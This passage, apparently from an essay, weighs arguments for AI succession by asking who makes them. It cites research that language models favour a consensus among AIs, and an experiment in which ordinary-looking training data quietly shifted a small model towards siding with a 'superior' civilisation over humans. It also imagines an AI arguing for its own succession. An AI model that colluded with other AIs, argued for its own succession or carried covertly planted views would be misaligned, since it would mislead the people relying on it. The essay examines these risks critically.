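Shiller looks most like the campaigner. He would gain no land, and he asks his own species to make a sacrifice for others. British families who gave up sugar to protest slavery did something similar, and they were right about slavery. But they gave up only their own sugar, while Shiller's proposal would require a sacrifice from everyone. Many supporters of boarding schools for Indigenous children also had no land to gain and sincerely believed they were helping, so having no financial interest removes only one source of error.

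The head of an AI company more closely resembles the promoter of colonies, since he may profit if people accept the argument. An AI that argued for its own succession would resemble the promoter even more. How much to trust the argument therefore depends partly on who makes it, and checking its premises is safer than counting its supporters. Shiller's premises are easier to check than most because he sets them out.

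Real error rates cannot be calculated from the nine cases. People remember these cases partly because they went badly, and nobody kept a list of the settlers who decided that the inhabitants were using their land well and went home. Even an accurate error rate would only help settle the factual claim, not the question of rights.

### Asking an AI to judge

People who distrust human claimants might ask an AI to judge instead, but the AI may favour other AIs. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) studied how far language models change their answers to agree with others. The models did not discount a consensus among humans, but they showed their strongest in-group favouritism towards a consensus among AIs. The paper also cites earlier findings that models trained as helpful assistants prefer text by other models to text by people. A panel of AIs might therefore agree partly because its members favour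 each other's answers.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested models on 75 questions very close to the better-use argument. The questions set humanity against a more advanced civilisation, usually an alien one. One asks whether "the advanced newcomers or the native humans" have the better claim to the world. Another asks whether a future should belong to whoever can make the most of it. A few reverse the roles and ask whether humans could take a weaker species' world. A second AI model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how clearly it sided with the more advanced civilisation.

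Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, averaged below 0.06 before any extra training. Balanced answers and answers defending humanity both scored 0, so a low average doesn't show that the model favoured humanity. Ye and colleagues then trained copies of it on sets of about 150 ordinary-looking exchanges. After training on one set, which included advice on a résumé and plans for a trip to Tokyo, the average rose to 0.095, and 14 of the 75 answers leaned at least slightly towards the superior civilisation. The model generated an answer calling resistance "a moral failure" when the prompt asked whether resisting a morally and intellectually superior arrival would be mere stubborn pride.

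The change is small, the model is far weaker than those most people use, and the researchers had searched for training data that would have this effect. But the effect of such data is hard to predict by reading it. When 21 machine-learning researchers read samples covering all eight behaviours in the study, they correctly named a behaviour the data would cause in 63 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Whoever trains a model might therefore change its view of newcomers and natives without anyone noticing, so people who disagree about AI successors could not settle the matter by asking a model that one side had trained.
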